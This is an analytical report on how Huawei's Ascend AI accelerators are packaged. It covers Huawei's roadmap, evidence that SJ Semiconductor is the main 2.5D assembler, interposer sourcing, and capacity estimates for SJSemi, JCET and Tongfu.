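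Huawei has considered a package with four compute dies before, in a patent application that became public in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging tech* connected the design to rumours of an Ascend 910D and reported that Huawei had developed a packaging process comparable to CoWoS. But four dies the size of the 910B's, with 16 memory stacks, would cover about 4,200 square millimetres, or 4.9 reticles, and the application doesn't show that any factory could build such a package. Huawei's roadmap speech a few months later did not include the 910D, though Huawei said it had other chips in development.

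Huawei is also changing how the package connects to the rest of the system. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the 960 system uses near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light beside the package. This makes the electrical path much shorter, and the optical parts don't take up space on the interposer.

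### Huawei's plan to 2030

He Tingbo, who leads Huawei's semiconductor business, set out the longer plan in May 2026. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) argues that 2.5D packaging will eventually hit a geometric limit. If a square compute die has sides of length N, its computing power grows with its area, N², but memory signals, network signals and power all cross its edge, which grows only with N.

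Using several dies doesn't avoid this limit. Four dies of 20 by 20 millimetres in a square block have the same outer edge as one die of 40 by 40, because their inner edges face each other. Faster memory helps, since each wire carries more data. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 4 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic and 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. The 950DT has 1 petaflop and 4 terabytes per second. Bandwidth per operation is only a tenth lower on the 970, so by Huawei's own figures the limit will have little effect before 2029.

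According to the paper, Ascend packages will combine several dies, "2.5D fan-out" and 3D stacking until about 2030. The stacking will use microbumps or standard-pitch hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper. Huawei therefore plans to use more than 2.5D packaging in that period, but the 3D stacking doesn't necessarily involve compute dies, because HBM is itself a 3D stack with microbumps. The interposer material is also unclear from the term "fan-out". Packaging engineers often use it for organic layers, but in this paper it also means the wiring that leaves the edges of a die.

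The Ascend 990 is supposed to introduce LogicFolding in 2030 or 2031, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting one circuit across two or more stacked layers of transistors. The method requires very fine hybrid bonding. The contacts in Huawei's 2026 phone processor are 1.5 micrometres apart, so each unit of area holds 900 times as many as it would with microbumps spaced 45 micrometres apart.

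Huawei reports that folding raised the phone processor's transistor density from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, SemiAnalysis cautions that Huawei divides the number of transistors in all layers by the area of one layer, so the reported density rose without the transistors becoming smaller.

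Heat may be harder to manage in an accelerator than in a phone. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), a follow-up by the same author, argues that folded chips run cooler because moving data uses most of the energy and folding shortens the distance signals travel. The measurements supporting this argument come from the phone processor. Epoch estimates that such a chip uses perhaps 10 watts, compared with 600 for the Atlas 350 card.

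### How far can a bigger package make up for older transistors?

Epoch calls Huawei's near-term roadmap "largely a packaging roadmap". SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. The 970 is supposed to be four times as powerful as the 950, but Epoch expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only 20%. If design and clock speed stayed the same, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much logic area, or 2,700 square millimetres. With eight memory stacks, the package would cover about four reticles.

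For memory-bound work, more packages can make up for older transistors quite well. The table shows how many 950DTs match one Nvidia B300 on paper, using Epoch's B300 figures of 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 13.5 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic.

| To match one B300 in | 950DT packages | Compute dies | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 7 | 14 | 28 |
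| (One B300) | – | 2 | 8 |

Matching the B300's bandwidth with 950DTs takes the same number of memory stacks and about the same area of logic, because the 950DT's dies are half as large. Epoch finds that the two chips also offer equal bandwidth per dollar, using a market price of $40,000 for the B300 and its own assumed price of $20,000 for the 950DT.

The comparison is much worse for arithmetic, where matching one B300 takes seven 950 packages. Together they need seven times the compute dies and three and a half times the memory stacks of a B300, and the memory is scarce. Putting all 14 compute dies into one package would not solve this, because they would fill more than six reticles before any memory was added. A B300 does about three times as much 4-bit arithmetic per square millimetre of logic as a 950. Transistor density explains only part of the gap, and Epoch also points to differences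 in circuit design, clock speed and power.

Large packages are also harder to assemble. A 960DT with four compute dies, eight memory stacks and two input/output dies would need 14 successful placements. If each placement had a 99% chance of success, 87% of packages would survive, but at 95% that would fall to 49%. Nvidia is also making its packages larger, and it has better transistors. According to Epoch's account of TSMC's roadmap, CoWoS will grow from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 14 in 2028, so Huawei would have to enlarge its packages considerably to keep the gap from widening.

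Huawei has also responded by connecting more packages. Its CloudMatrix 384 system has 384 packages, with 768 compute dies and 3,072 memory stacks, while Nvidia's 72-processor Blackwell rack has 144 compute dies and 576 memory stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei system has more total computing power than the Nvidia rack but draws about four times the electricity, and more than twice as much per operation. Buyers have accepted the higher power use. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 systems with the 910C. At 384 packages each, that would be at least 384,000 packages.

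## Who packages Ascend chips?

SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) probably does most of the 2.5D assembly for Ascend, but the evidence is indirect because Huawei doesn't publish its packaging suppliers and SJSemi withholds the name of its largest customer. Other firms may do part of the work, since one company can bond the dies to an interposer and another can mount the result on a substrate.

### SJSemi's share of the market

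SJSemi earned about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024, according to China Insights Consultancy data that Chen and Li cite from the company's prospectus. TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) puts SJSemi's share of the world market at about 8%.

The count shows that SJSemi had no large domestic rival selling 2.5D packaging that year. It measures revenue rather than the number of packages, and it doesn't identify the buyers. A consultancy could also miss a plant that works only for Huawei and publishes no accounts.

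If the count is right, SJSemi's rivals earned little from 2.5D packaging in mainland China. SJSemi's multi-die packaging business, which includes 2.5D, brought in 2.08 billion yuan in 2024. Even if all of that came from 2.5D, the whole mainland market was about 2.45 billion yuan, which left at most 370 million for its rivals. That is about 720 yuan, or $100, for each of the 507,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei shipped that year.

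That is probably too little. SJ Semiconductor cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that packaging and testing a mainstream AI chip costs nearly as much as making its logic. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that Huawei paid around $170 per logic die, so packaging and testing might cost nearly $170 for a 910B and twice that for a 910C. At those costs, the rivals could not have assembled all of the 2024 Ascends, and could have assembled more than half only if they did no other 2.5D work and every chip was a 910B. The cost ratio is a rough guide because it describes chips made on newer processes than Huawei's.

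### Who is customer A?

SJSemi's largest client is listed in its prospectus as "customer A". According to TrendForce, this client's share of revenue rose from 40.56% in 2022 to 74.40% in the first half of 2025, and the five largest clients together account for more than 90%.

These percentages cover all of SJSemi's services, including bumping, wafer testing and small packages for phone chips, but customer A must buy some multi-die packaging. In the first half of 2025 it paid SJSemi about 2.36 billion yuan, while everything except multi-die packaging brought in only 1.40 billion from all customers. Customer A therefore spent at least 0.97 billion yuan on multi-die packaging, or 54% of SJSemi's revenue from that service. The same subtraction for 2024 gives at least 0.81 billion yuan, or 39%.

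Those sums are large enough to cover Ascend packaging. If SJSemi assembled all 507,000 of the 2024 packages for customer A, it received 1,600 to 4,100 yuan (roughly $220 to $570) for each. The lower figure uses the minimum customer A must have spent, and the upper one assumes it bought all of SJSemi's multi-die packaging.

Huawei is the obvious candidate for a Chinese customer with orders this large, and customer A's share grew most in 2023, when volume 2.5D packaging probably began in China. This doesn't prove that customer A is Huawei, though. SJ Semiconductor notes that several Chinese AI chip designers have launched products with multi-die packaging, and Huawei could be ordering through another company, as it did when it obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo.

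Even if customer A is Huawei, some of the revenue may not come from Ascend. SJSemi's multi-die business includes stacked packages for phone and watch processors, and Huawei makes phones and watches.

### What a probe-card maker's sales reveal

The best outside evidence comes from MaxOne, a Suzhou company that makes probe cards, the sets of fine needles that touch each die during a wafer test. MaxOne also withholds the name of its largest customer, which it calls "Company B" and describes as a world-renowned chip design company. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, argues that Company B is Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

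Kharon's case is good. Old MaxOne job advertisements named Huawei HiSilicon as a user of its products. Hubble, a venture-capital arm of Huawei, invested in MaxOne in 2021, and a senior Huawei employee who had overseen procurement joined the board a year later. CSC Financial (2025) adds, in a letter supporting MaxOne's stock listing (*上市保荐书*), that MaxOne classes Company B as a related party. It also warns investors that MaxOne would suffer if restrictions hit Company B's chip design, wafer supply or packaging. Neither MaxOne nor Huawei answered Kharon's questions.

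MaxOne did name its next two customers for 2024. SJSemi accounted for 22% of its sales and Quliang Electronics, a packaging company in Fujian province, for 14%. CSC Financial reports that Company B and the known testing of its chips by other firms made up 81.84% of MaxOne's revenue that year. That left only about 18% for everything else, so SJSemi must have tested at least some Company B wafers. At least 18 percentage points of the 36% that SJSemi and Quliang bought together, or nearly half, must have been for Company B's chips.

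If Kharon is right about Company B, HiSilicon was a customer of SJSemi in 2024. The filings are stronger evidence for this than a press report would be, because the link follows from sales figures that MaxOne and its bank had to disclose. But the figures cover wafer testing, not packaging, and HiSilicon designs phone processors and many other chips besides Ascend. Kharon also calls SJSemi a partner on Ascend but gives no details.

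Analysts told Kharon that suppliers hide their Huawei business because they fear American sanctions. SJSemi has less to fear than most, since it is already on the Entity List. It may still want to protect its customer or avoid alarming investors.

### What the press and investors believe

Trade reporters treat SJSemi's partnership with HiSilicon as established. Li calls SJSemi a major packaging and testing partner of HiSilicon in *HiSilicon ally SJ Semi taps domestic lithography to scale advanced packaging output*, and Wang describes it similarly in *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*. Both descriptions could apply to a company that packages Ascend chips or to one that only bumps and tests phone chips.

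SJSemi's share price rose by more than 80% in the nine trading days to 8 December 2026, during which Huawei began selling an Ascend 950 cloud service abroad. *“借势”华为昇腾，2900亿盛合晶微“坐享”国产算力红利* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, attributes much of the rise to a general belief that SJSemi is Ascend's core packaging supplier. Investors may have other evidence for this belief, but they may also be relying on the same market share and anonymous customer.

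### A different account, with SMIC, Tongfu and JCET

In 2024 Liang and Yeh, citing Tencent Technology, wrote that SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips and interposers, then sends them to packaging firms such as Tongfu and JCET, which mount them on substrates and test them. Their description covers Chinese 2.5D packaging in general. It leaves out SJSemi and does not mention Ascend.

This is compatible with SJSemi's 85% share if different firms do the two halves of the assembly. SMIC could make the interposer wafers, SJSemi could bond the dies and memory to them, and Tongfu or JCET could mount the finished modules on substrates. SJSemi would then collect most of the revenue that a consultancy counts as 2.5D. Tongfu or JCET might record its part as ordinary flip-chip packaging, which also involves soldering silicon face down onto a substrate.

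The companies' history makes such an arrangement plausible. SMIC and JCET founded SJSemi together in 2014. SMIC sold its 55.87% stake in 2021, but the two companies have continued to cooperate closely in manufacturing and packaging, according to The Star. Some people may also have continued to think of SJSemi as part of SMIC, which would explain why an industry account might credit SMIC with SJSemi's work.

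However, SJSemi can do the second half itself, because its silicon 2.5D process includes mounting on a substrate, for finished packages more than 75 millimetres on a side. It might outsource this step when its lines are full or when a customer wants a second supplier. Alternatively, the arrangement that Liang and Yeh describe could apply only to other Chinese accelerators, not to Ascend.

Later reporting suggests that Tongfu was not yet a major Ascend packager. In December 2026, 金融界 cited industry research that Tongfu "may" receive a share of orders, wording that would be unusual for an established supplier. The only evidence for JCET is Liang and Yeh's general account.

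### Where do the silicon interposers come from?

SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) can finish a silicon interposer. It lists among its core techniques grinding the back of the wafer to expose buried vias and stitching several exposures together to make interposers of about three reticles. For its silicon process, it doesn't list etching the vias or filling them with copper. The wafers may arrive with that work already done, or SJSemi may do this work itself but have no special technique to advertise.

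SJSemi buys materials itself, but it earns its money by processing wafers that customers supply. Huawei could therefore order its own interposer wafers from a foundry and have them delivered to Jiangyin with the logic wafers.

A shortage in 2026 also suggests that SJSemi gets interposers from an outside source. The company told investors that "core materials" for multi-die packaging were in short supply. 金融界, citing unnamed industry sources, identifies these as HBM and high-end interposers with TSVs, and reports that some media describe SJSemi as having capacity but no materials. If SJSemi made all its own interposers, a shortage of them would be a shortage of capacity, not materials. But the company did not name the materials, and it may already make some interposers, since it is developing the third generation of a silicon carrier with thick copper wiring, mainly for optical products.

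SMIC is the most likely foundry for the interposers. They have no transistors, so SMIC would not have to use its scarce advanced lines to make them. Only Liang and Yeh name SMIC as the maker, though, and they add that it trails TSMC in interposer production and has limited capacity to divide among its Chinese customers. They also name UMC of Taiwan and the American company GlobalFoundries as possible makers, but either would probably need a US licence to supply Huawei. Huajin, a Chinese developer of high-end interposers, was still in pilot production and customer trials in December 2026.

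If the interposers come from SMIC, new bonding machines in Jiangyin would not raise Ascend output unless SMIC also made more interposers.

### Does Huawei have a packaging plant of its own?

Apart from SJSemi, Quliang is the packaging company with the clearest ties to Huawei. Kharon notes that the US government put Quliang on the Entity List specifically for supporting Huawei. According to 金融界, news media reported as early as 2022 that Huawei was developing advanced packaging with Quliang and giving it technical help. None of this shows that Huawei owns the company.

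Quliang was already doing a good deal of wafer testing in 2024. Its purchases of probe cards and related products made up 14% of MaxOne's sales, or about 90 million yuan, compared with about 140 million yuan for SJSemi. The testing could have been for phone chips, and a firm can test many wafers without having a 2.5D line.

Quliang may play a larger role in Ascend packaging in the future. The Fujian provincial government has disclosed that Quliang plans to spend 6 billion yuan on three packaging lines for high-performance logic chips and three for HBM, all due by June 2028. 金融界 cites industry research that Huawei is preparing Quliang to be its second supplier of CoWoS-L, the version of TSMC's process that uses silicon bridges. The first supplier is presumably SJSemi. But SJSemi's own bridge process had completed verification by mid-2026 and was not yet in mass production, so the research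 is probably about future Ascend packages.

Huawei has reason to want another supplier it can influence. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Kharon that Huawei has long tried to build an end-to-end supply chain, using domestic or affiliated firms where it can. If such a supplier already packages Ascends in volume without publishing accounts, SJSemi's actual share of the work is below 85%.

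| Candidate | Step | Type of evidence | Strength for Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJSemi | Bonding dies to the interposer | Audited accounts, consultancy's market count, MaxOne's sales, press descriptions | Fairly strong, but circumstantial |
| SJSemi | Mounting on the substrate | Company's description of its process | Moderate |
| Tongfu | Mounting on the substrate | General press account, unnamed industry sources | Weak |
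| JCET | Mounting on the substrate | General press account | Weak |
| Quliang | Wafer testing now, bridge-based packaging later | MaxOne's sales, Entity List, provincial plan, unnamed industry sources | Moderate for Huawei wafer testing, weak for Ascend packaging |
| SMIC | Making silicon interposers | General press account, past ownership of SJSemi | Weak to moderate |

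## What can SJ Semiconductor build, and how much?

SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) can build 2.5D packages as large as any Ascend now in service, and its main expansion project has room for several times as many as Huawei ships in a year. It is less ready for the larger packages Huawei plans from 2027, because its processes for those have only recently passed its own tests.

SMIC and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor, which started with bumping, in August 2014. According to *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2026), a brokerage note, it was the first company in mainland China to offer bumping for 14-nanometre chips and has the mainland's largest capacity for bumping 300-millimetre wafers. It launched a multi-die packaging brand in 2019, but Chen and Li write that the company was still setting up the process and preparing its first products in 2022.

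SMIC received $397 million for its majority stake in SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) in 2021. No shareholder controls SJSemi now. The largest, a Wuxi investment fund, held about 11% before the company listed in Shanghai on 21 April 2026. The listing raised 4.78 billion yuan (about $660 million) after costs.

SJ Semiconductor's managers have worked in both chip fabrication and packaging. According to the brokerage note, the head of research spent more than ten years as a development manager at TSMC, the chairman was an executive vice-president of SMIC, and another senior manager worked at Amkor.

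### What is in production and what is still in trials

SJ Semiconductor says how mature each of its processes is in its unaudited half-year report of August 2026, using its own labels. Its directors vouch for the report's accuracy, which makes outright invention unlikely, but the label "large-scale mass production" has no fixed meaning.

| Process | Stated capability | Stated stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
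| Microbumps | 20 micrometres apart, 12 across | Large-scale mass production |
| Silicon interposer | About 3 reticles, more than 10 dies | Large-scale mass production |
| Organic interposer | Lines and gaps of 2 micrometres, up to 6 metal layers | Small trial runs |
| Silicon bridges | Up to 6 reticles | Full-process validation complete |
| 3D stacking with microbumps | Bumps 20 micrometres apart or less | Large-scale mass production |
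| 3D stacking with hybrid bonding | Contacts 10 micrometres apart or less | Full-process validation complete |

The silicon interposer process matters most for today's Ascends. SJSemi can handle interposers at least 50 millimetres on a side (2,500 square millimetres, or about three reticles). Interposers this large tend to bend, which SJSemi reduces by adjusting how much of the interposer the dies cover. It also uses a temporary carrier to keep thin interposers from breaking.

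The "mass production" label applies to the silicon process as a whole and may not apply to its largest size. SJSemi lists a research project to refine the process for interposers of up to two reticles until it is mature enough for volume production. Another project aims to make packages with very large silicon interposers bigger, cheaper and higher in yield. Both were in trial production in June 2026. If three-reticle packages were already running smoothly in volume, SJSemi would have less need to refine the process for two-reticle ones.

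This hardly matters for the current Ascends. The 910C reportedly uses two interposers of about 1.2 reticles each, and the 950DT's compute dies and memory cover roughly 1.4 reticles, so each interposer would fit within two reticles even with some extra space. A 960DT with four compute dies would need about three reticles, which is in the part of SJSemi's range where volume production is least certain. Huawei could avoid the problem by again splitting the package across two smaller interposers, but the links between the dies would be slower.

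For larger packages, SJSemi finished developing a six-reticle silicon-bridge process in the first half of 2026 and presented it at a Shanghai trade fair on 12 October. According to 东方财富网's *盛合晶微：单颗封装尺寸达6倍光罩的2.5D硅桥技术完成阶段性验证* (2026), the process had passed a stage of validation and was ready for trials with customers' products. Customers still have to design a chip for the process, then test and approve it, before volume production can start.

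"Full-process validation" may mean only that SJSemi has shown it can build the whole structure, while it is still checking how well the result works and how long it lasts. The project list still has the first-generation bridge process under "debugging and validation", and the project's goals include electrical and reliability tests. The list has the same label and similar goals for hybrid bonding.

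In the first half of 2026, SJSemi spent 100 million yuan on bridges and 116 million on hybrid bonding, together 56% of its spending on the listed research projects. It spent 31 million on the silicon interposer process.

A six-reticle interposer also makes the second half of the assembly harder. A square one would be about 71 millimetres on a side. SJSemi says it can already handle packages of 75 millimetres "or more", but a 75-millimetre package would leave a margin of only 2 millimetres on each side of the interposer. The company has separate projects for very large packages and for mounting several dies on large substrates, and both were at the debugging stage in June.

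SJSemi's organic interposers have lines as fine as those in TSMC's version, but it makes them only in small trial runs. They could become useful quickly if a customer wanted them. SJSemi's fan-out package for single chips, which also spreads wiring beyond the edge of a die, went from small trial runs in late 2025 to what the company classed as large-scale mass production by mid-2026. This shows how fast SJSemi can move with a simpler product, but a large organic interposer with several dies is harder to make.

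In November 2025, Chen and Li's summary of SJ Semiconductor's prospectus described both of the company's 3D stacking methods as still in development, but the microbump version reached volume production in the first half of 2026. This version places dies on top of a wafer with working circuits, so Huawei could in principle use it to stack memory or input/output circuits with an Ascend compute die. No public evidence shows that any current Ascend is built this way.

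SJSemi gives a contact spacing of "10 micrometres or less" for hybrid bonding. Ten micrometres is far coarser than what Huawei plans for the Ascend 990 in 2030 or 2031. Contacts 1.5 micrometres apart, as in Huawei's 2026 phone processor, are 44 times as dense as contacts 10 micrometres apart. SJSemi's wording allows for a finer process but is not evidence of one.

### Is there a generation gap with TSMC?

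SJ Semiconductor claims that it is not a technological generation behind the world's leaders in 2.5D packaging with silicon interposers. In the same report, it says it will keep catching up with the world's most advanced level. Both can be true, because the first claim covers only one type of interposer.

The claim is fair about the size of silicon interposers. TSMC's CoWoS page lists a maximum of 3.3 reticles, compared with SJSemi's three. The difference is around 130 square millimetres, enough for one more memory stack of the size used in the original 910.

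SJSemi's microbumps are also closely spaced by international standards. *HexaMesh* gave 30 to 60 micrometres as the usual spacing in 2022. At 20 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 2,500 bumps, about five times as many as at 45. The extra density helps when a designer controls both sides of a connection, as with two compute dies, but it does little for HBM because the memory standard fixes the positions of the stack's bumps.

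But TSMC no longer uses single silicon interposers for its largest packages. Epoch's account of TSMC's roadmap lists 5.5-reticle packages for 2026, well above the limit for silicon, so these must use another type of interposer, most likely one with bridges. SJSemi has a slightly larger six-reticle design, but its largest process in volume production is still three reticles. TSMC's largest packages therefore have about 1.8 times the area of anything SJSemi makes in volume.

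SJSemi's earlier multi-die packaging probably took about a year to go from first products to volume production. If the bridge process takes about as long and has a committed customer, volume production could begin in late 2027. TSMC plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, so SJSemi's packages would probably still be smaller than TSMC's when the bridge process matured.

The gap in volume is much wider. TrendForce puts SJ Semiconductor's share of the world market at about 8%, so all other suppliers together earned more than 11 times as much. This share measures revenue, so the gap in wafers could be larger or smaller, depending on each company's prices. SJ Semiconductor warns investors that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have worked in this field for years and are still expanding.

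SJSemi's share has probably fallen since. Its multi-die revenue grew by only 2.6% in the first half of 2026, when it also reported tight supplies of core materials. SJSemi cites a forecast by the research firm Yole that the world market for 2.5D and 3D packaging will grow by an average of 21% a year from 2025 to 2031, though the market may have grown at a different rate in those six months.

Most of this gap matters little for Ascend in the short term, because Huawei's current designs don't require 5.5 reticles. The lack of a mature bridge process matters more as Huawei adds compute dies to make up for SMIC's older transistors.

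### How much capacity does SJSemi already have?

Ascend shipments give a rough minimum for SJSemi's capacity, if SJSemi packaged all of them. SemiAnalysis projected shipments of 805,000 Ascends for 2025, of which 653,000 may have been 910Cs. If each 910C has two small interposers and every other Ascend has one, they would need about 1.46 million interposers. At 47 interposers per wafer, that would take 31,000 wafers, or 2,600 a month.

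If a quarter of the assembled modules failed, the number of wafers SJSemi needed would rise to about 3,400 a month, plus whatever its other customers ordered. If other companies did part of the work, or the shipment estimate is too high, SJSemi would have needed fewer. The calculation also assumes two interposers per 910C, which is reported but unconfirmed. If each 910C uses one large interposer instead, the wafer count would be about a fifth higher.

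Profit margins are weak evidence of how busy the lines were. Chen and Li report that SJSemi's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 7% in 2022 to 32% in the first half of 2025. They list capacity utilisation, prices and product mix among the causes. A year later the margin had slipped to 30%. SJSemi attributes part of its higher costs to depreciation and labour for new capacity. The lower margin would fit a company adding machines faster than it can fill them, but lower prices could have the same effect.

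SJSemi expanded its production lines in the first half of 2026. The value of its unfinished construction and uninstalled equipment fell from 2.24 billion yuan to 1.44 billion over those six months, mainly because it finished installing machines and put them to use.

### The 16,000-wafer project

SJSemi's largest expansion with a published capacity is an 8.4 billion yuan project in Jiangyin, with 4 billion coming from the share sale. At full production, it will add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging and 80,000 of bumping. A separate project will add 4,000 wafers a month of 3D stacking.

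Some of the capacity for 16,000 wafers a month may already be running. The provincial government listed the project as a major one in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In April 2024 Jiangyin's high-tech zone announced the same target, 192,000 wafers a year, for SJ Semiconductor. The company says it spent 12.3 billion yuan on plant, equipment and other long-term assets between 2022 and mid-2025, although that covers all its businesses. Adding 16,000 wafers to an estimate of its current monthly capacity may therefore count some machines twice.

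Bumping capacity is unlikely to limit the project's output. If all 16,000 wafers carried packages the size of the 950DT, about 27 to a wafer with two compute dies each, they would need 864,000 good compute dies a month. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, so if only 35% of them worked, SJSemi would have to bump about 17,000 logic wafers a month. Bumping the interposers as well would bring the total to roughly 33,000, or about 41% of the planned 80,000. Most of the new bumping capacity is probably for other chips.

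### From wafers to packages

The number of packages depends mainly on the size of the interposer. One of 1,600 square millimetres, or about 1.9 reticles, would suit a package like the 950DT. One of 2,574 square millimetres, or three reticles, would suit a 960DT with four compute dies. By the usual formula for pieces per wafer, a wafer holds about 27 of the smaller interposers or 14 of the larger ones. At full capacity for a year:

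**Packages per year = 16,000 × 12 × interposers per wafer × yield**

SJSemi's yield is unknown, so the table uses assumed yields of 90% and 60%. These are roughly the chances that ten placements all succeed if each one has a 99% or 95% chance of success, respectively.

| Interposer size | Interposers per wafer | Packages a year at 90% yield | Packages a year at 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 mm² | 27 | 4.7 million | 3.1 million |
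| 2,574 mm² | 14 | 2.4 million | 1.6 million |

Even the lowest figure is twice the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis projected for 2025. With the smaller interposer and 90% yield, SJSemi could package that many with about 2,800 wafers a month, or 17% of the new capacity. With the larger interposer and 60% yield, it would need about 8,000 wafers a month, or half of that capacity.

The formula gives a somewhat low count for interposers this large. If they are square and laid out in a grid, and the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, a wafer fits 32 of the smaller ones or 16 of the larger ones. That would raise the totals by about 19% and 14%, respectively. Oblong shapes and saw cuts could reduce or cancel those gains.

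This correction is small compared with the reasons for treating the table as an upper limit on what the project can do for Ascend. The most important reason is that the 16,000 wafers are not all for AI chips. According to Chen and Li, the project also covers SJSemi's stacked packages for phones and watches. A wafer of phone processors counts toward the total just as a wafer of Ascends does. SJSemi's plans don't fix how capacity is split between the two, and it can probably shift some equipment between them as orders change.

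SJSemi has other customers for its 2.5D packaging. Its largest customer, probably Huawei, accounted for at least 54% of its revenue from multi-die services in the first half of 2025. If Ascend received 54% of the new wafers, the figures at 90% yield would fall to 2.5 million packages with the smaller interposer or 1.3 million with the larger. This is only an illustration, since the customer's spending may include phone chips and its share of revenue may differ from its share of wafers.

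Wafer capacity also doesn't measure mounting and final testing, which SJSemi does one package at a time. A line that processes 16,000 interposer wafers a month, with 27 modules on each, would produce 432,000 modules a month before losses. SJSemi would need enough equipment to mount and test that many, or another company to do part of the work.

Testing these chips takes special equipment because they draw so much power. SJ Semiconductor lists a project to build its own test systems for packages of 500 and 1,200 watts, and the project was in trial production in June 2026. This shows that more powerful packages require suitable test equipment as well as extra bonding machines. It isn't evidence of a current shortage, because the company can already test 2.5D packages.

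Factories also lose hours to maintenance, product changes and uneven deliveries, and lines need time to reach their planned rate. At 80% utilisation, for example, each figure in the table would fall by a fifth. SJSemi can't use any of this capacity for Ascend without interposers, memory and logic dies.

The table gives the limit for one project. SJSemi's total capacity also includes any that existed before the project, and the plants that the company began building in 2026 will add more.

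### The plants begun in 2026

SJSemi broke ground on two more projects within seven weeks. The first, begun in Jiangyin on 12 May, will cost about 9.8 billion yuan. SJSemi says the plant will support its bumping, wafer-level and multi-die businesses. The project's name includes the phrase "multilayer fine-linewidth system integration", which is close to the wording SJSemi uses for the wiring in its organic and bridge interposers. SJSemi may therefore intend to make its larger packages there in volume.

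Its capacity can only be guessed from its cost. If it had the same mix of work and cost per wafer as the 16,000-wafer project, 9.8 billion yuan would buy enough capacity for about 19,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging and 93,000 of bumping. Bridge packages need more steps, so a plant that concentrated on them would probably process fewer wafers for the same money.

The other project, begun on 29 June in Shanghai's Lingang district, will cost about 10 billion yuan and produce 3D stacks, so it won't directly add to the supply of ordinary 2.5D packages. But it could become important for Ascend if Huawei goes ahead with its plan to stack more of the package later in the decade.

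Neither plant could have affected Ascend output in 2026, and a large contribution in 2027 is unlikely, since SJSemi has to finish the buildings, install the equipment and get customers to approve the new lines. Paying for the plants may also take time. Together they cost 19.8 billion yuan, about four times what the share sale raised. SJSemi had 9.3 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, some of it meant for the earlier projects, and its operations brought in 1.5 billion in the first half of the year. It will probably have to borrow, sell more shares or build in stages. It has said that it will invest in the Shanghai plant as construction progresses and that the final sum may change.

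The expansion could also be too large. When SJ Semiconductor listed, it warned investors that if the industry builds too much capacity, prices could fall, lines could stand partly idle and the company could make a loss. Companies routinely include such warnings in listing documents. When later asked whether there would be too much packaging capacity, SJ Semiconductor replied that it would plan its capacity according to market demand.

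## What can JCET, Tongfu and other Chinese firms add?

By the end of 2027, Chinese companies other than SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) could probably assemble between 100,000 and 400,000 Ascend-size packages a year, most of them at JCET. They can add more in the second half of the assembly, which is mounting finished modules on substrates. But JCET and Tongfu both do a lot of business with foreign customers, so they have reason to be careful about working for Huawei.

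JCET and Tongfu are both far larger than SJSemi, though little of their work is 2.5D packaging. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy that the smaller packager Silicon Integrity hired for its planned Hong Kong listing, estimates mainland China's advanced packaging market at 96.7 billion yuan in 2024. Its ranking doesn't name the competitors, but their founding years and stock exchanges identify them. JCET is first with 25.8 billion yuan, followed by Tongfu with 16.0 billion and Huatian with 9.7 billion. SJSemi is fifth with 4.7 billion.

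2.5D work was worth about 2.45 billion yuan that year, only 2.5% of the mainland's advanced packaging. Most of the rest is work such as bumping and flip-chip packaging, which needs no interposer. Frost & Sullivan also credits five of Silicon Integrity's seven competitors with 2.5D or 3D technology, but it counts any technology a company has disclosed, whatever its stage.

### JCET and XDFOI

JCET (长电科技) calls its main process for multi-die packages XDFOI. Its *2025 年半年度报告* (2025) defines XDFOI as an extremely high-density fan-out packaging solution. Fan-out packages usually have organic wiring layers, so XDFOI probably doesn't need a silicon interposer.

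This could help Huawei, since high-end silicon interposers were reportedly scarce in 2026. To connect HBM, JCET would need wiring about as fine as that in TSMC's organic interposers. To package an existing Ascend this way, Huawei would have to redesign the interposer and then test the new package, because an organic layer bends and expands differently from silicon and has its own wiring rules.

According to *赋能先进封装技术，聚焦关键领域* (2025), a brokerage note on JCET, the company's XDFOI technology covers 2.5D and 3D integration, has reached mass production and is used in high-performance computing, AI, 5G and car electronics. A 5G or car chip may need only a small package without HBM, so the note doesn't show that JCET can make Ascend-sized packages in volume. JCET's announcements of its 2025 and first-half 2026 results don't show this either, because they give no package size, wafer count or customer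 for XDFOI.

Sales figures suggest that JCET's volume of advanced multi-die packages was still small in 2025. JCET (2026) says its Jiangyin subsidiary, JCET Microelectronics, was increasing capacity for "high-end intelligent" applications. JCET probably makes its most advanced multi-die packages there, and the subsidiary's products had reached mass production by the end of the year. Its 2025 revenue was only 204 million yuan, less than 1% of the 27 billion yuan JCET reports for advanced packaging. By comparison, SJSemi's multi-die business brought in about 1.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 alone.

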